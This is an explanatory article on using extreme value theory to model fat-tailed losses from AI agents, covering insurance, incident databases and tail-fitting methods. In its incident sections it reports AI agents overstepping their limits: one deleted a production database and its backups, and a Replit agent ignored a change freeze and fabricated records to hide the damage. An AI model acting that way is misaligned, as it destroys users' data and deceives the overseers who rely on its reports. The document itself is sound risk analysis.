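# Extreme value theory and fat-tailed losses from deployed AI agents

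## Heavy tails and why averages become unreliable

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a body of data, such as the highest flood on a river or the costliest fire in an insurer's files. Engineers and insurers use it to estimate the chance of events bigger than any they have seen. The same problem now comes up with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software or other tools with little human oversight of each step. Companies use agents to place orders, move money and change code, and some of those actions go wrong. Nobody yet knows whether most of the total harm will come from ordinary mishaps or from a few enormous events.

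If ordinary mishaps account for most losses, a company that has run an agent for a year can average its losses and budget for the next year. An insurer can do the same across its customers to set a premium, and a regulator can treat a falling average as progress. If a few large events account for most losses, a low average may mean only that none of those events has happened yet.

Cyber insurers spent years settling what counts as a hack and when a policy pays, and they are now reworking those policies for AI agents (Claims Journal, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, 2026). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, warns that insurers who pull back could delay the technology. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90%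 of insurers' exposure to agents was in older policies that neither name the risk nor charge for it. Better information about each agent would help, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) simulated portfolios of insured agents and found that such information does not make up for a premium formula that leaves out capital for tail losses and shocks common to many customers.

### Frequency and severity

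Actuaries split losses into frequency, the number of loss events in a period, and severity, the size of each one. Average frequency times average severity gives the expected loss for the period, which is where a premium or a budget normally starts. (The multiplication assumes that the number of events and their sizes are unrelated.)

AI incidents may be becoming less frequent relative to use while the worst losses grow. Trout and colleagues' indices show that publicly recorded incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The worst single losses seem to have grown over roughly the same period. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and in 2025 Google faced a lawsuit over AI search results whose false claims allegedly cost a solar company,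 Wolf River Electric, tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

The evidence for both halves of that picture is weak. Trout and colleagues consider the incident data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions, and a handful of court cases is too few to estimate a severity distribution. A refund chatbot or a search feature is also barely an agent. Their structural argument seems stronger. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause an accumulation event, in which a single cause produces losses for many organisations at once. From this they conclude that agent losses could become heavy-tailed, not that they already are.

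### Three tails with the same median

The useful quantity for severity is the exceedance probability, P(X > x), which is the chance that a loss X is larger than some amount x. A distribution's tail is the way this probability falls as x grows.

Suppose that half of all losses from some agent exceed $10,000. That fixes the median and leaves the tail wide open. Three standard distributions fit the description. Under an exponential distribution, every further $10,000 halves the exceedance probability. Under a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the loss follows the familiar bell curve; σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm. Under a Pareto distribution the exceedance probability is a power of the loss size:

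P(X > x) = (L/x)^α, for x at or above L.

L is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. In the table below, σ is 2, α is 0.74, and L is set at about $3,900 to give the intended median.

| | Exponential | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Above $100,000 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 11 |
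| Above $1 million | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 94 | 1 in 60 |
| Above $10 million | effectively never | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 330 |
| Above $100 million | effectively never | 1 in 485,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Mean loss | $14,400 | $73,900 | infinite |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its exceedance probability, the probability of a loss greater than x, falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Both the lognormal and the Pareto are heavy-tailed. A distribution is fat-tailed if it meets the stricter condition that its exceedance probability falls roughly as x to the power −α. The Pareto follows this power law exactly, and many other distributions approach it at large x. Analysts fit one of these, the generalized Pareto distribution, to losses above a high threshold. It is fat-tailed when its shape parameter ξ is positive, in which case ξ equals 1/α.

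The lognormal and the Pareto are hard to tell apart in ordinary data. At $100,000, the lognormal in the table has the larger exceedance probability. Further out, each tenfold increase in loss size divides the Pareto's exceedance probability by 5.5, while it divides the lognormal's by about 12, then 39, then 134. Someone with a few dozen losses, nearly all under $1 million, would struggle to say which distribution produced them. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, warns against taking comfort when data look lognormal, because a lognormal behaves like a thin-tailed distribution when its variance is low and like a very heavy-tailed one when its variance is high. Even so, every lognormal has a finite mean and variance.

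### Which averages exist

A Pareto distribution with tail index α and minimum loss L has a mean of αL/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and an infinite mean otherwise. The mean is 3L at α = 1.5, 11L at 1.1, and 101L at 1.01, so a small revision to the tail index, from 1.1 to 1.01, multiplies the expected loss by about nine.

The mean is the first of a series of averages called moments. The nth moment is the average of X^n, and the variance depends on the second moment. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, state that the nth moment of a Pareto distribution is infinite exactly when α is n or less. Pareto losses therefore have a finite mean and variance when α is above 2, a finite mean but not a finite variance when α is above 1 and at most 2, and neither when α is 1 or less.

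The tail exponent α determines whether the mean loss is finite. We can sort losses into bands, each covering sizes ten times larger than the band before. Losses in each band are ten times larger and 10^α times rarer than those in the previous band, so the band adds 10^(1 − α) times as much to the mean. With α = 1.5, each band adds less than a third as much as the previous one, so the total converges. With α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and with α = 0.74, each adds about 1.8 times as much as the previous one. The bands continue indefinitely, so in both of these cases the total grows without limit.

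Papers differ in which exponent they report, so readers should check. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* uses the exponent of the probability density, which is the tail index plus 1. His exponent of 1.80 for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980 therefore corresponds to a tail index of 0.80, and his condition for an infinite mean, an exponent of 2 or less, corresponds to a tail index of 1 or less.

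### How the law of large numbers fails

Averaging past losses works because of the law of large numbers. If losses are independent and come from one distribution with a finite mean, the sample mean (the total divided by the number of losses) converges to the true mean as the record grows. Chen and Wang note that when the true mean is infinite, the sample mean tends to infinity, so more data tends to make the average larger instead of more accurate.

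How fast it grows follows from the size of the largest loss. In a record of n losses the largest will typically be around the level that one loss in n exceeds. Setting (L/x)^α equal to 1/n gives x = L·n^(1/α), a result that Bouchaud and Potters, in *Theory of Financial Risk*, contrast with the exponential case, where the largest value grows only with the logarithm of n. If α is below 1, n^(1/α) grows faster than n itself. The largest loss then outruns anything that an ordinary average times n could produce, and the total can only keep pace by being of the same order as its largest member. Divide by n, and the typical sample mean grows roughly as n^(1/α − 1). (At α = 1 exactly this exponent is zero, and the growth is merely logarithmic.)

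With α = 0.74, as in the table, the exponent 1/α − 1 is about 0.35, so going from 100 losses to 10,000 multiplies the typical sample mean by 100^0.35, or about five. The typical largest of 100 losses is about $2 million, which alone adds $20,000 to the average. The typical largest of 10,000 is about $1 billion, which adds $100,000. Under the exponential distribution with the same median, the typical largest loss would grow from about $66,000 to $133,000, and its contribution to the average would shrink from $660 to $13.

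If losses have a finite mean, the largest loss's share of the total goes to zero as the record grows, and Taleb recommends plotting that share to check whether the mean exists. But when α is below 1, the total in a long record averages 1/(1 − α) times the largest loss, however long the record gets. For α = 0.74 that is a little under four times, so one event out of ten thousand, or out of ten million, typically accounts for a sizeable fraction of all the harm.

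The largest of n losses tends to rise with n even when the distribution stays the same, so a rising record for the worst AI incident doesn't by itself show that the tail is getting heavier. Trout and colleagues present the rising record under the heading of thickening tails, but if the number of incidents doubles each year and α is 0.74, the typical record loss should grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year with no change in the tail. Agents may well be getting more dangerous per incident, but a string of broken records during a boom in usage is weak evidence for it.

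The sample average is also unreliable when the mean is finite but α is only a little above 1. Taleb calculated how many observations it takes to estimate the mean as precisely as 30 observations do for a bell curve, using one-tailed stable distributions, a family with power-law tails. It takes 737 at α = 1.5, about 1.9 million at 1.25, and nearly 2 × 10^14 at 1.125. The average of a short record also tends to be too low in such cases, because most observations fall below the true mean. Taleb puts the share at 92% for the power law behind the "80/20 rule". With only a few hundred losses, the sample average is about as unreliable at α = 1.1, where the true mean is finite, as at 0.9, where it is infinite.

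### Value at Risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often describe the tail with a quantile instead of an average. For a loss X, Value at Risk (VaR) at level p is the smallest amount t for which P(X ≤ t) is at least p. At 99%, it is the amount that one loss in a hundred exceeds. Expected shortfall at 99% is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, formally defined as the average of VaR over all levels from 99% to 100%. Both measures can apply to single losses or to a year's total.

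For single losses from the three distributions in the table, the 99% VaR is about $66,000 for the exponential, $1 million for the lognormal and $2 million for the Pareto. The expected shortfall is about $81,000 for the exponential and $2.7 million for the lognormal, and it is infinite for the Pareto. VaR is always finite, as Chen and Wang point out, whereas expected shortfall is infinite whenever the mean loss is infinite. For a Pareto with α above 1, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times VaR, which is three times VaR at α = 1.5 and eleven times at α = 1.1.

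So VaR is still defined when the tail is very heavy, but it only marks where the worst 1% of losses begins and doesn't measure how bad they get. The lognormal and the Pareto differ by only a factor of two in VaR, even though almost all of the danger in the Pareto lies beyond that point. Expected shortfall measures the losses beyond VaR, which matter more, but it requires a finite mean.

### Why a finite sample mean proves little

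The sample mean is always finite, even when the distribution's mean is infinite, because a record contains finitely many losses and each one is finite. Chen and Wang, following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, point out that this holds for every distribution and therefore cannot count against any of them. Distributions differ in whether the sample mean settles as data accumulate. Newman imagines collecting many separate records and averaging each one. Most of the averages may be modest, but now and then one must be huge, because the mean of all the records pooled together has to grow without limit. When the mean is infinite, the average of one record is therefore a poor guide to the average of the next.

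A simple calculation can produce a distribution with an infinite mean. In an example Chen and Wang use, 1 is divided by a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The result follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1, whose mean is infinite even though every draw is finite. Real losses do have a ceiling, since no organisation can lose an infinite sum, but an infinite-mean model may still describe them well over the range that data can cover.

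If a deployer recorded 100 losses from the Pareto distribution in the table, there would be about a three in four chance that none exceeded $10 million. Losses in such records average about $75,000, close to the true mean of the lognormal in the table, $73,900. A deployer with one of these records could not tell from the average alone whether the underlying distribution has a finite mean.

For the same reason, years of small losses cannot rule out a fat tail, although one very large loss can rule out a thin one. Taleb gives the example of Argentina's stock market, whose estimated tail became much heavier in one day, with the crash of August 12, 2019. He advises estimating the tail index α from the losses instead of averaging them. If the estimate is safely above 1, the mean can be calculated as αL/(α − 1), usually with less error than the sample mean.

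## Defining an AI agent loss and counting the losses on record

Estimating a tail index requires a list of losses. For AI agents, the choice of which losses to list can change the estimate more than the choice of curve does. The analyst must decide what counts as one event, whose losses to include, how to treat harms that have no price, and how large a part the AI must have played. These criteria differ between public databases, and sometimes between entries in the same database.

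### A clear case with no price on it

In April 2026 a coding agent destroyed the live database of PocketOS, a company that runs a management platform for rental businesses. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*, it was working on a task in a staging environment (a test copy of the system) when it used a broadly scoped access token to delete the live database and its backups at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records. The newest surviving copy of the data was three months old, according to Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*

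Few losses can be attributed to an agent as clearly as this one. There was no attacker, and the agent took the destructive step, although someone had issued a token with far more permissions than the task needed. The OECD's summary describes the harm as an outage, lost data and chaos for customers, but gives no sum of money. To use the case in a severity fit, an analyst would have to estimate the cost of rebuilding the data, the revenue PocketOS lost and its customers' losses, and two careful analysts could reach very different totals.

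Other deletions pose the same problem. Trout and colleagues describe a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and fabricated about 4,000 records that concealed the damage. The losses with exact amounts tend to be payments and thefts, because a receipt or a ledger records the amount. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems*, a list of incidents and the parties linked to them, includes an unauthorised purchase of $31.43 by OpenAI's Operator agent and a theft of $6.34 billion, about 200 million times as much. If an analyst drops every incident without an exact amount, thefts will dominate what is left, and the tail of their losses may differ from the tail for deleted databases.

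### One cause, many losses

Suppose 1,000 companies run copies of the same agent, and a faulty update makes each copy destroy $50,000 worth of data. An analyst could record one loss of $50 million or 1,000 losses of $50,000. The total is the same, but only the $50 million entry would be far out in the tail. The right choice depends on who will use the estimate, because a company deciding whether to deploy the agent stands to lose $50,000, while an insurer that covers all 1,000 companies stands to lose $50 million.

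Splitting the event distorts the analysis most when the analyst then treats the pieces as independent. If each company has a 1% chance of such a failure each year, the expected total is $500,000 a year whether the failures are independent or share one cause. The total would exceed $1 million in fewer than one year in 500 if the failures were independent, but a single shared cause would produce no losses in 99 years out of 100 and a $50 million loss in the remaining year.

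Insurance contracts use aggregation clauses to set out when many claims count as one loss. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify in AI policies what factor must link the claims. A shared model version would be an obvious candidate, though it could group failures that have little else in common.

The public databases have no consistent rule for what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database assigns one incident number to an espionage campaign in which a group allegedly used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. It assigns three to three intrusions that Claude models made during cybersecurity evaluations by Anthropic and the firm Irregular, all dated July 30, 2026. Either treatment is defensible, but using both makes a count of incidents hard to interpret.

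The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which builds its entries automatically from news coverage, goes much further. One entry, *AI-Driven Scam Gangs Cause $88 Billion in Losses Across Asia-Pacific* (2026), treats a year of scams by many criminal groups as a single AI incident. If it were included in a tail fit as one loss, it would be the largest observation, about 14 times the size of the Binance theft. Entries also overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (2026) cites the $285 million theft from the trading platform Drift, and *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) includes the same theft in a total of more than $600 million.

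### Deaths and other harms

Some of the worst harms are not monetary. The AI Incident Database lists an agent that allegedly deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs and another that reportedly sent Philadelphia police a fabricated homicide tip. Plaintiffs have also filed wrongful-death suits over AI products.

MIT's incident tracker deals with this by rating the severity of harm instead of estimating its monetary cost. A language model reads every incident in the AI Incident Database and scores the harm in 13 categories. MIT reports that the model agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. The ratings are useful for sorting incidents, but they can't be used to estimate a tail index. A power law describes how much rarer a loss becomes when it is, for example, ten times larger, and the ratings don't specify how many times worse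 a "catastrophic" harm is than a "severe" one.

The alternative is to put a price on each death, say $10 million. If every large loss on the list consists of deaths, changing the price multiplies the whole tail by a constant and does not change α. In a mixed list, the price determines whether fatal accidents or financial losses rank highest, and those may have quite different tails. It seems better to fit financial losses and deaths separately and combine them only when a decision requires it.

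### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own report. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance caught the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, on behalf of a fake company. After several rounds of interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

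On October 20, the attackers used the compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. Within four minutes they had drained 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets. They then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

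Sources disagree about how much the AI tool mattered. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the one new element (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He said the other steps relied on classic methods such as a poisoned package manager and reused credentials, and added, "None of it required a model." Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI makes hacking much easier (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). In that remark he was speaking about hacking in general and did not identify any step that depended on AI. Landymore (2026), in the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames employees who had AI write their code. Neither Segal nor Zhao is disinterested, since Segal's company developed a system for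 spotting suspicious activity on video calls and Zhao founded the exchange that lost the money.

A rule that counts any loss involving an AI system would include the whole $6.3 billion. The AI Incident Database lists the theft as Incident 1817 and names the government of North Korea, which denies involvement, as the deployer. A stricter rule would count the theft only if it would have failed without the AI. That rule would exclude the theft if the attackers had another way to reach those two developers, which outsiders can't easily establish. A rule limited to harm from an agent's own mistakes would exclude the theft because thieves were directing the tool.

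The loosest rule in use counts losses that AI merely failed to prevent. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) counts a theft as an AI incident because a wallet maker's AI tools had missed the flaw that thieves later exploited. By that standard, every successful attack on a company that uses AI for security could count as an AI loss.

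It also matters whose loss the analyst counts. By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted, and recovering all of it would reduce the loss to roughly $3.45 billion. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses in full. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by October 31. The theft might therefore barely appear in a record of customers' losses, even though it would be one of the largest in history in a record of companies' losses.

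The table below adds the theft to 200 other losses that average $1 million each. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* multiplies each loss by a score for how far the agent's actions caused it. The 10% share in the table is an illustrative value for that score.

| Treatment of the theft | Amount added | Mean loss | Theft's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | none | $1 million | none |
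| 10% attributed to AI | $630 million | $4.1 million | 76% |
| Net of frozen and intercepted assets | $3.45 billion | $18 million | 95% |
| Counted in full | $6.3 billion | $32 million | 97% |

The other 200 losses barely matter once the theft is on the list. Attributing 10% of every loss to AI would shrink all the losses by the same factor and leave α unchanged, but attributing 10% of this loss alone makes the tail look much thinner. An analyst who chooses the attribution rule after seeing the theft can therefore get almost any mean from $1 million to $32 million. It is safer to set the rule beforehand, keep disputed events in the record with a note of the AI's role, and publish the fit both with and without them.

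### What the public records hold

The AI Incident Database is the main public collection, and it has grown quickly. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database then held. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025) reports that the database assigned incident IDs 1153 to 1253 between August and October 2025, or about 34 a month. By late November 2026 the IDs had reached at least 1817, an average of more than 40 a month since October 2025. The highest ID is not the total number of incidents. Atherton also notes that some incidents surfaced late, so any such record probably undercounts the most recent months.

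Few of these incidents resemble PocketOS. In MIT's tracker, deepfake video generators account for more incidents than any other type of system, and people caused about half of all incidents intentionally. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI rarely appear. A severity distribution fitted to those cases would mostly describe fraud and copyright disputes.

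Even counts of lawsuits differ widely. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025. That is nearly three times the 249 in the study Sellers covers, presumably because the two counts use different definitions or sources.

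The best available measure of frequency is the composite index by Trout and colleagues. It shows incidents doubling each year from 2023 to 2025 but falling by about 80% relative to usage. They tested the result by leaving out one or two component series at a time, which shows whether a single series drives the trend but can't detect a bias that all the series share.

One such bias seems quite likely, since incidents such as deleted databases become less newsworthy as they recur, and a smaller share may reach the public record. If that share had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level over those two years, the true rate of incidents per unit of use would not have improved at all, though a fall that steep would be surprising. The index also covers frontier AI in general rather than agents specifically, and it counts incidents without measuring their size. An insurer whose customers' usage grows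 with the market would still face twice as many incidents each year.

### How recording distorts the tail

Small losses are missing from the record because people have little reason to report them. Suppose agents cause 1,000 losses of $10,000 and ten losses of $1 million. The true average is about $20,000. If the record includes all ten large losses but only 50 of the small ones, the recorded average is $175,000. The record then understates frequency by a factor of about 17 and overstates average severity by a factor of about nine. These errors partly cancel when frequency is multiplied by severity, but the estimated total loss is still only about half the true total.

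Press coverage also distorts the slope of the tail. Suppose losses follow a power law with tail index α, and the chance that a loss of size x gets recorded is proportional to x^β. The recorded losses follow a power law with index α − β. If a tenfold larger loss is twice as likely to be recorded, β is about 0.3. A true index of 1.2 would then look like 0.9, which would make a finite mean look infinite. The distortion stops at the size above which every loss is recorded, because a probability can't exceed 1. An analyst should therefore fit only losses above that size, if there are enough of them.

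The number of reports about an incident is a poor substitute for a missing loss amount, because coverage depends on more than the size of the loss. The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports for the Claude Code espionage campaign and four for the Binance theft.

Insurers' claims files don't depend on press coverage, but they also have gaps. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, although it isn't among the top 20 causes in claims data. Allianz says this is because insurers file AI losses under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and most can't track them yet. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) similarly describes four AI loss scenarios from the insurer AXA XL, each involving different policies. Both companies sell insurance and so have some interest in presenting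 the hidden risk as large, but the filing problem they describe is easy to believe.

Claims files also cut off the tail. For a loss S, a policy with deductible D and limit C pays at most

min(max(S − D, 0), C).

Salangsang warns that a policy with $5 million of cover may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. If losses follow the Pareto distribution from the previous section, with α = 0.74 and an infinite mean, and there is no deductible, then under a $500,000 limit about one claim in 36 would appear in the file at exactly $500,000. The average payment would settle at around $42,000, compared with around $86,000 under a $5 million limit. Both averages look stable, but they reflect the limit as much as the risk. An analyst can partly correct for this by recording capped claims as "at least $500,000" and using statistical methods for censored data.

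Nobody appears to have published a severity distribution fitted to real losses from AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* states that closed claim histories for agents do not yet exist and uses 25,000 simulated episodes instead, so the tail depends on the simulator's assumptions. Trout and colleagues propose three measures: a shared database combining public reports with policyholders' private data, mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, and a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme modelled on aviation's. Mandatory disclosure would help most with estimating the tail, if companies had to state the gross loss, the amount recovered and who bore the rest. Anonymous reports would mainly improve the count of small failures.

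## Fitting the tail with peaks over threshold

Peaks over threshold is the standard method for estimating the chance of a loss larger than any yet recorded. The analyst picks a high threshold, fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it, and extends the fitted curve beyond the largest recorded loss. Two limit theorems explain why one family of distributions can fit data as different as floods and fire claims, but both have conditions that losses from AI agents may not meet.

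### The two limit theorems

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Let M_n be the largest of n independent losses from one distribution. Suppose that constants a_n > 0 and b_n exist for which the rescaled maximum (M_n − b_n)/a_n approaches some limiting distribution that is not just a single point. Then, up to a change of location and scale, the limit must have the form

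P((M_n − b_n)/a_n ≤ x) → exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)).

The shape parameter ξ can be any real number, and at ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes exp(−e^(−x)). Engineers apply this theorem to records such as the highest flood of each year.

Keeping only the yearly maximum throws away a lot of data, since a bad year may contain several very large losses. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers every loss above a threshold u. Under the same conditions, as u rises towards the largest possible loss, which may be infinite,

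P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y above 0.

The right-hand side is the exceedance probability of the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale parameter σ is an amount of money and changes with the threshold. The shape parameter ξ is the same as in the theorem for maxima. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), the exceedance probability of the exponential distribution.

Both theorems assume that losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. That distribution must also lie in a "domain of attraction", meaning that its rescaled maximum approaches a limit. Nearly every textbook distribution satisfies this condition. For a positive ξ, Ghosh and Resnick (2009) state in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* that P(X > tx)/P(X > x) must approach t^(−1/ξ) as x grows, so the tail must be a power law in the limit. A few distributions have tails too heavy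 to meet this requirement, such as the log-Cauchy, whose exceedance probability falls only in inverse proportion to the logarithm of x when x is large.

Independence and stability are harder to assume. One faulty update can produce a thousand related losses. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) explains that analysts originally handled such clusters by keeping only the largest loss in each, the "peak" in the method's name. For an accumulation event, an insurer should use the total instead. Agents also change with each model release, so losses from different years may not share a distribution. This problem is discussed later, along with applying cyber and bank tails to agents.

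The theorems describe what happens in the limit as the threshold rises, but any real threshold is finite. For the lognormal, the difference can be large. Its limiting ξ is 0, the same as for the exponential, but it approaches that limit very slowly. For the lognormal in the first section's table, with a median of $10,000, the generalized Pareto that best matches the tail just above $1 million has ξ of about 0.63. That value falls to 0.47 at $10 million and 0.37 at $100 million. An estimate of ξ therefore describes the tail over the range near the threshold, and a clearly positive estimate doesn't prove that the power law continues forever.

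### What the shape parameter means

| Shape parameter ξ | Tail above the threshold u | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Stops at a largest possible loss, u − σ/ξ | Finite | Finite |
| 0 | Exponential | Finite | Finite |
| Between 0 and 1/2 | Power law with α above 2 | Finite | Finite |
| From 1/2 up to 1 | Power law with α above 1 and at most 2 | Finite | Infinite |
| 1 or more | Power law with α of 1 or less | Infinite | Infinite |

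When ξ is below 1, the average excess over the threshold is σ/(1 − ξ). With σ at $1.2 million, the average is $6 million for ξ = 0.8 and $12 million for ξ = 0.9. It is infinite at ξ = 1.

### Choosing the threshold

A hypothetical company has recorded 40 agent losses above $1 million in five years, an average of eight a year. A fit to the 40 excesses gives ξ = 0.8 and σ = $1.2 million.

Lowering the threshold to $100,000 might add hundreds of losses and reduce the statistical error. But most of the added losses would be ordinary mishaps, whose sizes may follow a different curve, so the tail estimate would be extrapolated mainly from mishaps. Raising the threshold to $5 million would reduce that bias but leave only about eight losses. Belzile and Davison suggest fitting at least 20 or so, whatever the size of the full record. A threshold of $2 million would leave the invented company with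 about 21.

If the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, so do the excesses over any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The company's scale should therefore rise from $1.2 million at a threshold of $1 million to $2 million at a threshold of $2 million. Analysts use this property to choose a threshold. They refit the curve at a series of thresholds, plot the estimates of ξ, and look for the lowest threshold above which the estimates stay roughly constant. These parameter stability plots can be hard to read because estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data and move together, which makes a flat stretch weaker evidence of stability than it appears.

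Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. They tried most of them on 3,311 daily totals of summer rainfall in Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016. Fourteen procedures based on the generalized Pareto or its extensions gave thresholds from about 14 to 53 millimetres and values of ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the 100-year rainfall all fell between 108 and 125 millimetres. Another 21 procedures, nearly all built on the Hill estimator described below, gave estimates from 48 to 348 millimetres.

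Rainfall is also a fairly easy case, with a thin tail and more than a century of records. In simulations by the same authors, maximum likelihood performed worse once ξ reached 0.5. They add that such tails are rare in applications, but losses whose mean may not be finite have a tail index near 1, which means a ξ near 1. Their results may therefore be too encouraging for such losses. They also note that most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail, so there is no correct threshold. Publishing the fit at several thresholds therefore seems more honest than defending one.

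### Fitting and checking the curve

Maximum likelihood picks the σ and ξ under which the observed excesses y₁, …, y_n would have been most probable. Software searches for the pair that maximises

ℓ(σ, ξ) = −n ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

The method works whether or not the mean is finite. Hydrologists often prefer L-moments, which are built from weighted averages of the data and behave well in small samples. But L-moment estimates are valid only if ξ is below 1, so they can't be used to check that condition.

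Maximum likelihood is also biased in short records. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, simulated samples of 20 to 50 exceedances and found that it tends to underestimate ξ. It also tends to overestimate σ, which partly offsets the error, but extrapolation far into the tail still tends to understate the extremes.

The usual check of fit is a quantile plot (Q-Q plot), which compares the sorted losses with the sizes that the fitted curve predicts. If the fit is good, the points should lie near a straight line. For the invented company, the curve predicts about $29 million for the largest of the 40 losses. But even if the curve were exactly right, the largest loss would fall between about $10 million and $540 million in 95% of such records, so the top point could lie far from the line without being evidence of a poor fit. The plot mainly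 tests the curve for smaller losses, where data are plentiful, but the analyst needs it for the largest ones.

A bend that involves many of the top points is more informative. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, plot Germany's yearly flood losses from 1980 to 2013 as a percentage of the value of its buildings. The points start along a straight line and then flatten over the 15 years with the worst losses. A Pareto distribution cut off at a maximum loss describes them better, and Albrecher and Beirlant estimate that maximum at 0.28% of the buildings' value. A plot of an insurer's agent claims could flatten merely because policy limits cap the payouts.

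### The Hill estimator

A second estimate of the tail helps to show how far the answer depends on the method. The Hill estimator uses the k losses above the threshold and averages the logarithm of each loss divided by the threshold:

H = (1/k) Σ ln(Xᵢ/u).

If losses above u follow an exact Pareto distribution, these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean ξ, so H estimates ξ and 1/H estimates the tail index α. The standard error of H is about ξ/√k, compared with (1 + ξ)/√k for the estimate of ξ from a generalized Pareto fit. With 40 losses and ξ = 0.8, these standard errors are about 0.13 and 0.28.

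The Hill estimator's extra precision depends on the assumption of an exact Pareto. A generalized Pareto distribution is an exact Pareto above the threshold only if σ equals ξ times u. For the invented company, that would require a scale of $0.8 million, but the fitted scale is $1.2 million. If the fitted distribution were correct, the Hill estimator would average about 0.99 on the company's losses, not 0.8. The analyst would report a tail index of about 1 and a mean on the edge of being infinite, when the true index was 1.25. Extrapolating from 0.99 with Weissman's formula, which is usually paired with the Hill estimator, would put the 100-year loss at about $750 million, more than double the generalized Pareto estimate. The error shrinks as the threshold rises, because σ/u approaches ξ, but with only 40 losses the analyst can't raise the threshold much.

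Analysts usually draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every k, and look for a stretch where it is steady. Chen and Wang suggest looking among the largest 1% to 5% of the sample, and show a plot of wildfire suppression costs in Alberta that steadies at a tail index of about 0.85. They also mention data on AT&T's shares for which the plot has no stable region. In a set of marine liability claims that Albrecher and Beirlant reproduce, the Hill estimates of ξ range from 0.8 to 1.1, so they don't establish whether the mean exists.

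### Why the mean-excess plot fails

Many actuaries start with a mean-excess plot, which shows the average excess over a threshold v for each possible v. If the excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto with ξ below 1, the true average excess is

(σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). A straight plot therefore supports the model. An analyst who measures the slope b can also estimate ξ as b/(1 + b).

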